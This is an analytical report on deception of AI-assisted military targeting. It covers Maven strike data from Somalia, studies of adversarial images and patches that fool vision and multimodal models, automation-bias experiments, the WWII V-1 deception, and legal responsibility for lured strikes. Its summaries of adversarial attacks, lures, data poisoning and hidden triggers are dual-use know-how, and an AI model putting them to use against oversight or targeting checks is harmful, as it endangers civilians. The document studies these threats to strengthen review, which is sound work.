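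| Checks in use | Stale records missed | Lures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer alone | 40% | 40% |
| Careful reviewer and software check | 12% | 36% |
| Relaxed reviewer and software check | 27% | 81% |

When reviewers are less careful, the new check still reduces errors like Minab, but it doubles the share of lures that get through. Central Command would probably notice only the drop in errors, since outdated records are common and nobody has confirmed a lure. The expectation that Maven would flag problems at Minab suggests that the concern is realistic, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

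The Yeshiva World's account does not mention rebuilding the civilian-harm team. Rebuilding it might do more against both problems than any other measure, because a team that maps where people are can find a crowded building without first working out whether its military appearance is genuine. The team would need its own sources of information, and people hidden from those sources would still be at risk.

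The Foreign Policy in Focus commentary criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. An audit would make luring riskier for an adversary by increasing the chance of exposure. An automatic pause is a harder choice, because an adversary could halt a whole targeting system by luring it into one terrible strike. A short pause limited to similar targets would benefit the adversary less and still give investigators time to find out whether the same error was about to recur.

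### Maven's first years in Somalia

A single strike like Minab cannot show whether AI has made US targeting more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, compares US strikes in the two years before December 2017 with strikes in the two years after. Maven's computer vision arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia that month, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson.

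Airwars' Somalia database goes back to 2007. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars' researchers combined official US statements with local news, social media posts, video and internal military documents. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures in the first three rows below, and the last row follows from them.

| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
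|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum death toll more than tripled, but much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths match the increase in strikes. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike, but this part is uncertain. "1 in 7" and "1 in 5" correspond to about 9 strikes in the first period and at least 31 in the second, and with so few cases a difference that size could easily arise by chance.

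This breakdown does not rule out that Maven contributed to the deaths, because Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks on them. If the software produced some of the extra strikes, it contributed to the deaths even if each strike was no more dangerous than before.

But other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk of each one. A better test would compare Somalia with a country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven did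 not arrive.

The technology's accuracy in Somalia is also unknown. Manson reported that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Somalia may not have been new terrain, since developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. The early models' accuracy is also weak evidence about the accuracy of the much larger system in use in 2026.

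The most serious gap is that nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven, and the military may not know either. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the US military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. Shabibi therefore could not compare strikes with and without the software. The study supports his narrower conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but it does not show that Maven increased it. The missing records would also hinder investigations of a lured strike, because investigators cannot ask what misled the software until they know it was used.

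## Experiments on whether a reviewer would catch a planted cue

After Minab, US Central Command added software checks to its targeting, but nobody has published a test of whether such checks, or the people who use them, would catch a deliberate lure. Researchers have studied the software and the people separately. Computer scientists still often succeed in fooling image-recognition software. Psychologists and political scientists have given people wrong advice from a machine, and the share who followed it ranged from fewer than one in ten to about two-thirds, depending on the experiment. None of these experiments showed people evidence planted to mislead both them and the software, as an enemy would do in a lured strike.

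### From the toy turtle to current models

The printed turtle that a computer classified as a rifle is an adversarial example, an input altered to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong result. Researchers already knew that tiny changes to a digital image could fool a classifier, but these usually stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) tried to make objects that would fool a classifier from almost any angle. They photographed their turtle 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and labelled it correctly in two. It labelled an unaltered printed turtle correctly every time.

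The team picked "rifle" at random from the classifier's list of labels, so the result is less military than it sounds. They also made a baseball that the classifier labelled an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. They had full access to the classifier, and an enemy would seldom have such access to an army's software.

Models have improved much since then, but they still have this weakness. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered images in ways people would barely notice and tested them on ten leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. On average, 77.1% of attempts made the model respond to a scene the researchers had chosen instead of the one in the picture, compared with 36.2% and 44.0% for two earlier methods. The researchers had no access to the models' inner workings.

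Such an attack also requires no new science. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used only basic techniques known for more than a decade and succeeded in 22% to 100% of attempts across six models. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

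Nie and colleagues found that more reasoning effort gave no reliable protection and could strengthen the attack. In an example from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model zoomed in on part of an altered image and described something "glitchy", but still gave an answer close to the one the researchers wanted.

All of these recent tests differ considerably from battlefield conditions. The researchers changed the image file before the model received it, whereas someone trying to deceive a drone would have to change the scene in front of its camera. That change would have to still work despite distance, weather and a poor video link. The detection software an army uses may also behave differently from a commercial chatbot.

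*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) tested software closer to the kind that draws boxes around objects in live video. The researchers added a patterned patch to pictures of people and ran them through eleven models small enough to run on a device in the field. To separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the clothing, they counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch. The pattern made the models fail on between 9% and 78% of these pictures. Liang and colleagues had full access to the models, and they too added the patches digitally.

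The experiment tested hiding a person, so it provides little evidence about how easily someone could create a false target. It does show that software can fail without any sign of trouble. An operator may notice a missing box, but a confident box in the wrong place looks just like a correct one. One model, Qwen3-VL-2B, failed on about 20% of the pictures, each time by drawing a box in the wrong place. Hiding people also matters for lures, because software that misses a person cannot warn that a civilian is there.

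*ARMOR* (2026) treats printed patches as a realistic threat to detectors for aerial images and describes a training method that makes the detectors harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues still regard the general problem as largely unsolved.

### Patterns that fool only machines, and cues that also convince people

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) summarises one explanation for why a model would classify a turtle as a rifle. On this account, a model trained only to get labels right will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that mean nothing to people. Changing those patterns changes the label, while the object looks much the same to a person.

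Human and machine vision do overlap somewhat, though. The same paper found that some alterations contain shapes people can recognise. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) found that people could often guess how a machine would label a deceptive image, although according to the paper they probably could not when the changes are too fine to see.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that some altered images also make people choose the wrong label more often when they have almost no time to look. The 2023 paper reports that accuracy dropped by about 10% when images were shown for 60–70 milliseconds. A 20-second review, like the one an Israeli officer described, is about 300 times as long, so even a rushed officer who looked at the turtle would recognize it.

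In the tests reported by *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, participants judged only about 30% of the altered images to be altered, but an officer who misses the alteration can still see what the picture shows. This protection disappears if the officer sees only a label, a score or a summary written by the software. The attacks that Zhang and colleagues describe similarly depend on people trusting a model's description of an image that looks normal to them.

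The warehouse that an army has disguised as a supply depot is a different problem, because it looks like a depot to both the software and the officer. Making models classify images more as people do might therefore prevent the mistake about the turtle without protecting the families in the warehouse.

Cues like the warehouse's are more dangerous to an army that uses a decision-support system, because they can mislead even a conscientious officer who examines the picture and finds that it supports the software's label.

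### Do people follow a machine's wrong advice?

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and another 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, and every image had a symbol marking either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

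When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online, although it had warned them that it could make mistakes. Accuracy fell from 72.1% on first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed their answer in 65.1% of cases when a plain machine displayed its verdict in a text box, and in 67.9% when the robot was a talking humanoid.

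The participants were not a military sample, and Holbrook and colleagues write that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. It was closer to a memory test than to examining a target, because participants could not go back and check the symbol. They were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which is mildly reassuring because a lure works only if the reviewer accepts that the target is an enemy.

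*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task closer to what junior military staff might do. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After answering, they usually received a suggestion, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The suggestion came from an AI system or a human analyst, and the researchers described this adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

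How often people switched answers after advice from the AI depended on how much they knew about the technology. The predicted rate was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Moderate knowledge seems to make people overconfident in AI. Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who had got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure the AI's influence, not how often it led people to a wrong answer.

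In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from what they saw. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

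Those percentages seem low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the others. These figures are more relevant to a planted cue, where the advice is wrong by definition.

Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study cannot prove it, because the cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the comparison group, and many more people had used AI by then. The cadets also volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit and were not responsible for a real strike.

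Cadets and civilians both rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues classify this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to accept it. The figure may exaggerate the problem, because the number of trials analyzed is close to the total number with AI advice in the easier rounds, so the analysis may include some trials in which the advice matched the participant's first answer.

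### Soldiers who distrusted the software

The study closest to real targeting found no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, used a close replica of a military's decision-support system for targeting. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the difference.

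This is hard to reconcile with the Israeli officers who described approving names in seconds. Both accounts may be accurate, because people in an experiment know that researchers are watching them and have no commander waiting for the next hundred targets. Kahn and colleagues also point out that an army's procedures can require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Naturally sceptical soldiers might then approve targets quickly because they are ordered to. Shereshevsky himself warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

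A reviewer can also distrust software without being able to spot its mistakes. The reported results show how the source of a recommendation affected approval, but not whether participants could tell a false target from a real one. A reviewer who rejects more of everything will stop a few more lures by chance, but will reject many real targets too.

Detailed information could even help a deceiver. Shandler and colleagues conclude that explanations encouraged people to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully, which should help when the software has made an ordinary mistake. But if an enemy has disguised the warehouse as a depot, the software's explanation will be based on the disguise. The officer will see an accurate account of why the building looks like a depot and may trust the label more.

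*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, also found scepticism. Participants questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. However, doubts about a machine's moral judgement may not extend to its ability to identify objects. An officer could refuse to let software decide how many deaths are acceptable and still trust it to identify a building as a depot.

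### Why the results differ, and what they leave out

Participants in Holbrook's experiments gave in to wrong advice far more often than the cadets did. The most likely reason is that the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory of a symbol. People seem fairly good at rejecting a machine's advice when clear evidence in front of them contradicts it.

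A lure takes away that advantage because the enemy has arranged what the officer sees at the warehouse to agree with the software. An officer with no automation bias, who ignored the label and judged only the picture, could still approve the strike. Low rates of automation bias therefore suggest that reviewers will catch accidental software errors, but they are much weaker evidence that reviewers will catch deception.

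The experiments probably also make people look more careful than they would be at work, because the advice in all three studies was wrong about half the time or disagreed with people at random. A useful targeting system would be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate. A reviewer who has seen the software get hundreds of targets right may stop looking for mistakes.

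Participants also gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, yet they still reversed it most of the time. Holbrook and colleagues nevertheless suggest a period of deliberation before the advice arrives as a possible safeguard. When software has already drawn a box around a building on the screen, the officer sees the machine's assessment first and may never form a separate one.

### A worked example

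In this example, which uses invented numbers, software nominates 1,000 targets. Of these, 945 are real military targets, 50 are accidental errors such as out-of-date records, and 5 are lures. Reviewers reject 80% of the accidental errors but only 20% of the lures, because somebody designed the lures to look like real targets. For simplicity, the reviewers approve every real target.

| | Nominated | Rejected | Approved |
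|---|---|---|---|
| Real military targets | 945 | 0 | 945 |
| Accidental errors | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Lures | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Review can greatly reduce total harm and still be weak against deception. It reduces the number of mistaken targets from 55 to 14, so an army that removed its reviewers because they miss lures would strike 41 more civilian sites. But review removes only one of the five lures, so the lures' share of the mistakes rises from 9% (5 of 55) to 29% (4 of 14).

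Review might reduce deaths less than it reduces mistakes. A deceiver who wants outrage would choose a crowded building, so suppose that an accidental error kills 2 civilians on average and a lure kills 20. Without review, the strikes would kill 200 civilians, half of them in lures. Review would cut mistakes by three-quarters but deaths only by half, to 100, with 80 of those in lures.

The army might not realise that it had a problem, because its reviewers catch 41 of 55 mistakes, or 75%, which would look respectable in an audit. Auditors would see the 20% catch rate for lures only if they counted lures separately, which they could do only if investigators had recognised them. An army could get a better estimate by adding test lures to the review queue during exercises and counting how many its officers reject.

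Making reviewers more suspicious of every nomination would not solve the problem. If they rejected an extra 10% of all nominations, they would on average reject 0.5 lures and about 95 real targets. Commanders would probably tell them to be less cautious.

The enemy could also try more lures if it noticed that most of them worked. If it tried 20 instead of 5, 16 would get through. The reviewers would be as good as before, but they would now approve 26 mistaken targets, 16 of which (62%) would be lures.

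### What a better review would need

The most useful improvement is to give reviewers information that the deceiver did not supply. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the best defences against automation bias encourage people to think critically about the software's output and verify it independently. For the warehouse, a reviewer could call a relief agency that knows where families have taken shelter, because disguising the building does not change what the agency knows.

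Zhang and colleagues describe a small example of how outside information can defeat a deceptive image. An attacker wants Grok, a chatbot, to announce falsely that a famous billionaire has died. Showing Grok a misleading picture and asking who died would not work, because Grok could look for other reports and would find none. The trick worked when the question was only who was in the picture. Grok named the man, and readers who saw his name beside a headline about a death would draw the wrong conclusion. A targeting officer who asks only whether a building looks like a depot could be fooled in a similar way. The officer could instead ask what else would be true if it were a depot, and check for that.

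The officer also needs access to information that the software did not select. Talbert (2026) warns in *The Triage Trap* that software can determine which options a commander gets to weigh. It may also determine which evidence the officer sees. If the system gathers five images that support the label and leaves out a report of children nearby, the officer can review the file carefully and still not know about the children.

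Checking takes time, which armies are trying to save. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper as saying that AI can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds. It also describes a US Army unit that used Maven to do with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003. Many of the people no longer needed may have done routine work, but a smaller team has fewer people who might happen to know the building being targeted.

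No experiment has established how many minutes a proper check needs. Ten minutes for each of the 1,000 nominations would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. An army that could not spare that many people might do better to spend half an hour on each of the 100 most doubtful sites, which would take 50 hours. These could include buildings that only recently began to look military and the kinds of buildings where families often shelter. Extra time helps little if the officer spends it on the same video, as Israeli troops did when they watched the camera at Nasser Hospital for days.

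An officer who finds a reason for doubt must also be able to act on it. War on the Rocks, which published Talbert's article, describes growing pressure to treat human judgement as a bottleneck. Each refusal counts against a reviewer whose superiors track approvals per hour, and the reviewer cannot usually prove that it saved anyone. It would help if a refusal stopped the strike until someone had answered the officer's question, and if another officer could not approve the strike on the same evidence. Some real targets would escape during the delay, which is easier to accept for a warehouse than for gunmen who are firing at troops.

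Someone should also look for civilians, separately from the people who look for enemies. According to the official account of al-Jadidah, every reviewer was right about the snipers but didn't know about the families, so better identification of the enemy would have changed nothing. Someone searching for civilians could find the families in the warehouse without working out whether the crates outside are real. In the worked example, if such a search found the civilians at half of the 14 mistaken sites and stopped those strikes, 7 mistaken strikes would remain.

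This works only if finding civilians can change the decision, which it might not under the limits on civilian deaths that soldiers have described in Gaza. Also, if the same model searches the same images for both enemies and civilians, one failure could affect both results.

### An adversary that plants several cues

A capable enemy would expect the army to check a second source and could try to mislead that one too. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Visible-Infrared VLMs* (2026) describes a pattern designed to fool models that use both ordinary and infrared images, though it was tested only digitally. Different sensors are also not necessarily independent. If someone has physically disguised a building, several cameras may agree only because they all record the same disguise.

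A second check helps much less if the same deception can mislead both, as with the two-source rule that Israeli analysts once followed. If every lure that fools the first check also fools the second, the second check raises confidence without catching any more lures. The number of sources that agree matters less than whether the same person could have influenced all of them. A photograph from last year and the relief agency's list are harder for the deceiver to control because they come from a different time or from different people.

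Each extra cue also takes effort, and it may involve another person who could talk or leave another trace for investigators. In the earlier formula, a lure with a 30% chance of a strike, a 10% chance of exposure and a cost of 1 was worth 1.25 units to the deceiver. Suppose that additional cues double the chance of a strike to 60%, but also double the cost to 2 and raise the chance of exposure to 25%. The lure is then worth only 0.25. If the chance of exposure stayed at 10%, the lure would be worth 2.5, so the extra cues would be worth adding for an enemy that could keep them secret.

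Consistent signs of an enemy also do not remove the signs of civilians. To defeat a separate search for civilians, the deceiver must also keep them hidden from neighbours, aid workers and anyone they might phone. Some lures would still get through. For example, if families arrived at night under heavy cloud, even a careful search might find no trace of them before morning.

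## Who answers in law for a deceived weapon, from the V-1 to AI

If a lure gets past the reviewers, one side has fired the weapon and the other has arranged for it to hit civilians, so each can call the other the attacker. No treaty deals specifically with deceiving military AI, so lawyers have to reason from general rules, expert manuals and earlier wars.

In a well-documented case from 1944, the British government knowingly tried to change where German flying bombs would fall. Its double agents misled Germany about where the bombs were landing. The government wanted them to fall short of central London, although this put people in the southern suburbs at greater risk.

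### False reports about the flying bombs

The V-1 was a pilotless missile with a warhead of about 850 kilograms. Germany launched more than 10,000 of them at Britain between June 1944 and March 1945, and 2,420 exploded in the London area, according to Evans and Delaney's *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*. V-1s killed 6,184 people in the UK, according to Alexander's *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*.

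The launch crews could not see where their missiles landed. Britain censored its newspapers, and German aircraft took no reconnaissance photographs of London from January 1941 until September 1944. The Germans therefore asked their spies in London to report the time and place of each explosion, but many of them were working for Britain.

About ten days into the attack, the average point of impact was in Dulwich, some four miles southeast of Charing Cross station, which the British thought was the target. Accurate reports would have led the crews to lengthen the range and bring the bombs into the crowded centre. J. C. Masterman, who had chaired the committee that supervised the double agents, describes the British plan to prevent this in *The Double-Cross System* (1972). The agents would exaggerate the number of bombs falling in the north and west and say as little as possible about those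 falling in the south and east. The crews would conclude that they were overshooting and shorten the range, and the bombs would fall further out, where fewer people lived.

The agents could not simply invent explosions. If a bomb hit St Paul's Cathedral, Masterman explains, it was no use reporting that it had hit a cinema in Islington, because the truth would soon reach Germany. R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer, described a subtler method. An agent would give the true location of a bomb that had flown unusually far, but the time of one that had fallen short. A photograph taken later could confirm the damage without revealing the false time. (Masterman remembered this trick as belonging to the later campaign against the V-2 rocket.)

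The Germans did have a check that the British knew nothing about. Some V-1s carried radio transmitters, and their signals suggested that the bombs were falling short. *Double cross*, a statistical study of V-2 impacts, recounts that Jones found a note on a captured German map. Someone had noticed that the signals conflicted with the agents' reports and had written that the agents were particularly reliable, so something must be wrong with the radio method. The Germans rejected accurate, independent evidence because they trusted the agents who were deceiving them. An army that cross-checks its targeting data could make the same mistake.

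### Morrison's objection

The military chiefs supported the plan, but Herbert Morrison, the minister for home security, did not. Edmonds (2014) writes in *Would You Kill the Fat Man?* that Morrison was uneasy about "playing God" by deciding who would live and die. Morrison was a policeman's son from south London and represented a very poor constituency in the east of the city, so he may have felt the burden on working-class districts more keenly than Churchill did.

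In cabinet papers quoted by the philosopher Susanne Burri, ministers said it was not the government's place to authorise action that would increase casualties in parts of south London, and that if people found out, "their position would be indefensible". They asked the deception staff to confuse the Germans instead.

Edmonds says that Churchill prevailed over Morrison but leaves out the cabinet's refusal. According to Masterman, the chiefs of staff resubmitted the plan and got a grudging directive in mid-August. The directive let the agents confirm and, within limits, strengthen the Germans' belief that they did not need to lengthen the range. By then the main V-1 offensive had only about three weeks left.

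Burri thinks the ministers had a point, because a government owes all its citizens equal protection. But their alternative, confusing the Germans, would also have changed who died, and nobody could have predicted which districts would suffer. It would have spared the ministers from choosing the victims, but it would not have protected everyone equally. Burri concludes that redirecting the bombs was the better choice because it was likely to save far more people.

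### How many lives it saved

The planners hoped to move the average point of impact about six miles further southeast. They estimated that this would save 1,600 lives a month compared with letting the Germans think they were on target, and 2,200 compared with giving them accurate information. Edmonds cites a scientific adviser's later estimate that the deception may have saved as many as 10,000 lives. That looks too high, because the main offensive lasted less than three months. Even at 2,200 lives a month, the total would be only about 6,000, and only if the plan had worked fully from the first day.

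Evans and Delaney mapped the V-1 impacts and concluded that the deception did not significantly alter where the missiles fell. They also cite German missile officers who said they had never changed their aiming points during the offensive.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because one purpose of the deception was to stop the crews from correcting their aim. If it succeeded, the crews would not have changed the range, and the map would show nothing unusual. But they might not have changed it even without the deception. Walter Dornberger, who led V-weapon development, said that most intelligence arrived too late to help with aiming.

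The later deception over the V-2 has a similar problem. Masterman reported that the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week in early 1945. *Double cross* found that the rockets scattered so widely, up to about 30 kilometres from the centre of the London cluster, that this shift was no greater than random movement. It found little or no effect on where the rockets fell, although the Germans almost certainly believed the reports.

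In the V-1 deception, the British government gave Germany false information, knowing it could change which British citizens were killed. This was not a lured strike, because Germany was already bombing London, nobody made a suburb look like a military target, and the planners wanted fewer civilians to die. Edmonds writes that MI5, the British security service, destroyed the agents' false reports because it realised that south Londoners might resent being used in this way.

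### The Oslo Manual and control of a weapon

The Oslo Manual, published in 2020, is a statement by international experts on how the law of war applies to newer technology. It does not bind states. Under Rule 45, a person who seizes control of a weapon system becomes responsible for its use "in accordance with the degree and the duration of the control exercised". A hacker who takes over an enemy drone and flies it into a market is therefore responsible for that attack.

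The Manual's commentary also considers hackers who interfere with a weapon without fully controlling it. Kwik explains how it treats different cases:

1. If the hacker knowingly or intentionally directs the weapon at targets of the hacker's choice, the hacker is responsible for the consequences.
2. If the hacker intends the weapon to hit civilians or to strike indiscriminately, the hacker is again responsible.
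3. If the hacker only foresees that the enemy's attacks will become indiscriminate, this may breach the general duties to take care of civilians and protect them from the effects of attacks. Kwik takes this to mean that the enemy is still the attacker.
4. If two sides are struggling for control and the weapon crashes and harms civilians, it may be impossible to hold either responsible.

The commentary is less clear than this list suggests. It introduces the third case by referring back to the circumstances of the second, in which a hacker intends the harm. Kwik's reading makes more sense of the text, since the third case would otherwise add little, but a court could read the commentary differently.

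A lured strike has the same intention as the second case but uses a different method. The army that disguises a shelter as a supply depot never touches the enemy's software. The enemy's officer still chooses the bomb, decides when to drop it and can refuse to strike. Rule 45 covers the deceiver only if misleading someone counts as control.

### Kwik's test of foreseeable harm

Kwik avoids some of this difficulty by asking what the deceiver wanted or could foresee. The first obstacle is that the law of war defines an attack as an act of violence, and a printed pattern or a toy turtle is not violent. Lawyers faced the same problem with cyber operations. Many now judge an operation by its effects, so code that causes a fatal train crash can count as an attack. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert manual on cyber warfare, limits this to foreseeable harm.

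Applying the same idea to the deception of AI systems, Kwik distinguishes five strategies.

| Strategy | What the deceiver wants the enemy's system to do | Is it the deceiver's own attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | Attack the enemy's own forces | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | Attack civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Agnostic false positive | Waste its fire, whatever it hits | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
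| False negative | Overlook the deceiver's forces | Usually not |
| Random drop | Become less accurate in general | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |

The toy turtles that drew fire onto villagers caused a civilian false positive. Because the deceiver wants civilians to die, the deception violates Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I, which bans attacks on civilians, and may be a war crime. The deceiver's guilt does not depend on whether the other side was careless.

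Even a deceiver with a lawful target has duties under this approach. An army that tricks the enemy's drones into attacking enemy tanks must check that the targets really are tanks and avoid excessive harm to civilians nearby, which might mean waiting until the road is nearly empty.

A diversion is harder to classify. Suppose an army protects its tanks by making the enemy's drones detect tanks where there are none. This may endanger nobody in open country, but in a town at midday the army can expect some of the shots to hit people, so Kwik would treat the diversion as an attack. The army would then have to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage and reduce the risk where it could. It could not excuse itself by saying that it did not care what the drones hit.

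Timing also affects what a deceiver can foresee. Someone who corrupts a system's training data may not know where, when or whether the enemy will use the system. Kwik thinks such an act is less likely to count as an attack. A hidden trigger that the deceiver can set off at a chosen moment is much more likely to count, because the deceiver can see who is in danger.

### Where Kwik departs from the Manual and from Boothby

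Kwik agrees with the Oslo Manual when the deceiver chooses the targets or wants civilians to be hit, but not when the deceiver only foresees indiscriminate strikes. On Kwik's reading, the Manual in that case leaves an attacker's duties with the side that owns the weapon. He would place them on the deceiver as well, because even a careful army may be unable to detect a pattern that people cannot see. Civilians might in practice go unprotected if only that army had to protect them from the strike.

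This reason is less convincing for a disguise that people can see, because an officer who looks at a shelter disguised as a depot might notice something wrong. Visibility doesn't matter when the deceiver wants the families dead, since Kwik's conclusion then rests on that purpose. But it weakens the case for extending liability to every visible decoy that might foreseeably draw fire towards civilians.

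William Boothby, a specialist in the law of weapons, gives more weight to what the deceiver wants. According to Kwik, Boothby calls redirecting violence away from its intended object a "parry". Someone who parries does not take on an attacker's duties, because they are not trying to use the enemy's munition as their own weapon. Boothby distinguishes parrying from deciding what the weapon will hit, so luring a weapon to a chosen target would not qualify.

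The treaty rules date from 1977 and did not apply to the V-1 deception, but under Boothby's view it would probably be a parry, with Germany as the only attacker. Kwik's test suggests the opposite, because British officials had estimated how many people would die under each policy. One of his examples of an agnostic false positive is British false reports that led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods, though he does not mention the V-1. The label does not fit the V-1 plan well, since its planners cared a great deal about where the bombs fell.

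Treating Britain as an attacker would not necessarily make the plan unlawful, but it would be awkward because the proportionality rule does not obviously allow civilians saved in another part of the city to be counted. Boothby's approach fits this case better.

Kwik's approach works better in the case of an army that saves its tanks by diverting drones into a market it knows is full. The army may sincerely wish that the drones would hit a wall instead. If that wish made the diversion a parry, the army would not have to weigh the shoppers' lives against the safety of its tanks. The fairest rule might require anyone who knowingly diverts fire towards civilians to justify it, with a reduction in civilian deaths counting as a justification.

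The argument for calling a lure an attack has another gap. Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as violence "against the adversary", but the people killed in a lured strike may be the deceiver's own civilians, and a court might decide that the definition does not cover them. The deceiver would still have broken other rules, because armies must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations and must protect civilians under their control. Kwik notes that these duties forbid a deception that will obviously cause a weapon to rampage through a crowded street, even if the deception is not itself an attack.

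### Corn's objection

Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to US Cyber Command, is more cautious about blaming the deceiver. His *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) considers AI systems that generate false radar, sound and heat signals to mislead other machines. Corn accepts that someone who takes actual control of a weapon and intentionally directs it at civilians is responsible. He argues that it is much harder to show that corrupting an enemy's decision amounts to control.

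On D-Day, the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches. Anyone could have foreseen that this might bring fighting to the residents, but it would be strange to say the Allies controlled the German soldiers who arrived.

The objection that the deceiver lacks control is strongest when software only advises an officer, because the deceiver supplies one false belief and the officer and the rest of the army decide everything else. But control is not the only basis for responsibility. A person who tells armed police that a harmless neighbour is about to shoot hostages does not control them, yet most people would hold the caller responsible if they killed the neighbour. The D-Day dummies differ from a lure mainly in purpose, because the Allies gained nothing from a French farmer's death.

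Corn also worries that shifting responsibility to the deceiver could relieve the deceived side of its duty to take precautions. An army that expected to be excused whenever the enemy had tricked it would have less reason to check its targets, and it would also have a reason to see trickery where there was none.

Article 51(8) of the Protocol guards against this by keeping the attacker's duties, including precautions, in force even when the enemy has broken the rules. The families in the shelter broke no rule and may not know about the disguise, so they should not lose the protection of a careful check because of what another party did to them.

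Kwik compares this to the use of human shields, where an attacker cannot carry out a disproportionate strike and assign the excess deaths to the side that used the shields. He cites the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual. That source matters because neither the United States nor Israel has joined the Protocol, so Article 51(8) does not bind them as a treaty rule. An argument against them would have to rely on customary law or on what their own manuals accept.

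Kwik's proposal does not completely answer Corn, however. Kwik says that when the deceiver counts as the attacker, the main responsibility moves to the deceiver. The weapon's owner keeps lighter duties, such as monitoring its systems and intervening when they endanger civilians, and is responsible only for deceptions it could have foreseen and identified. An army would probably prefer these duties to the full duties of an attacker.

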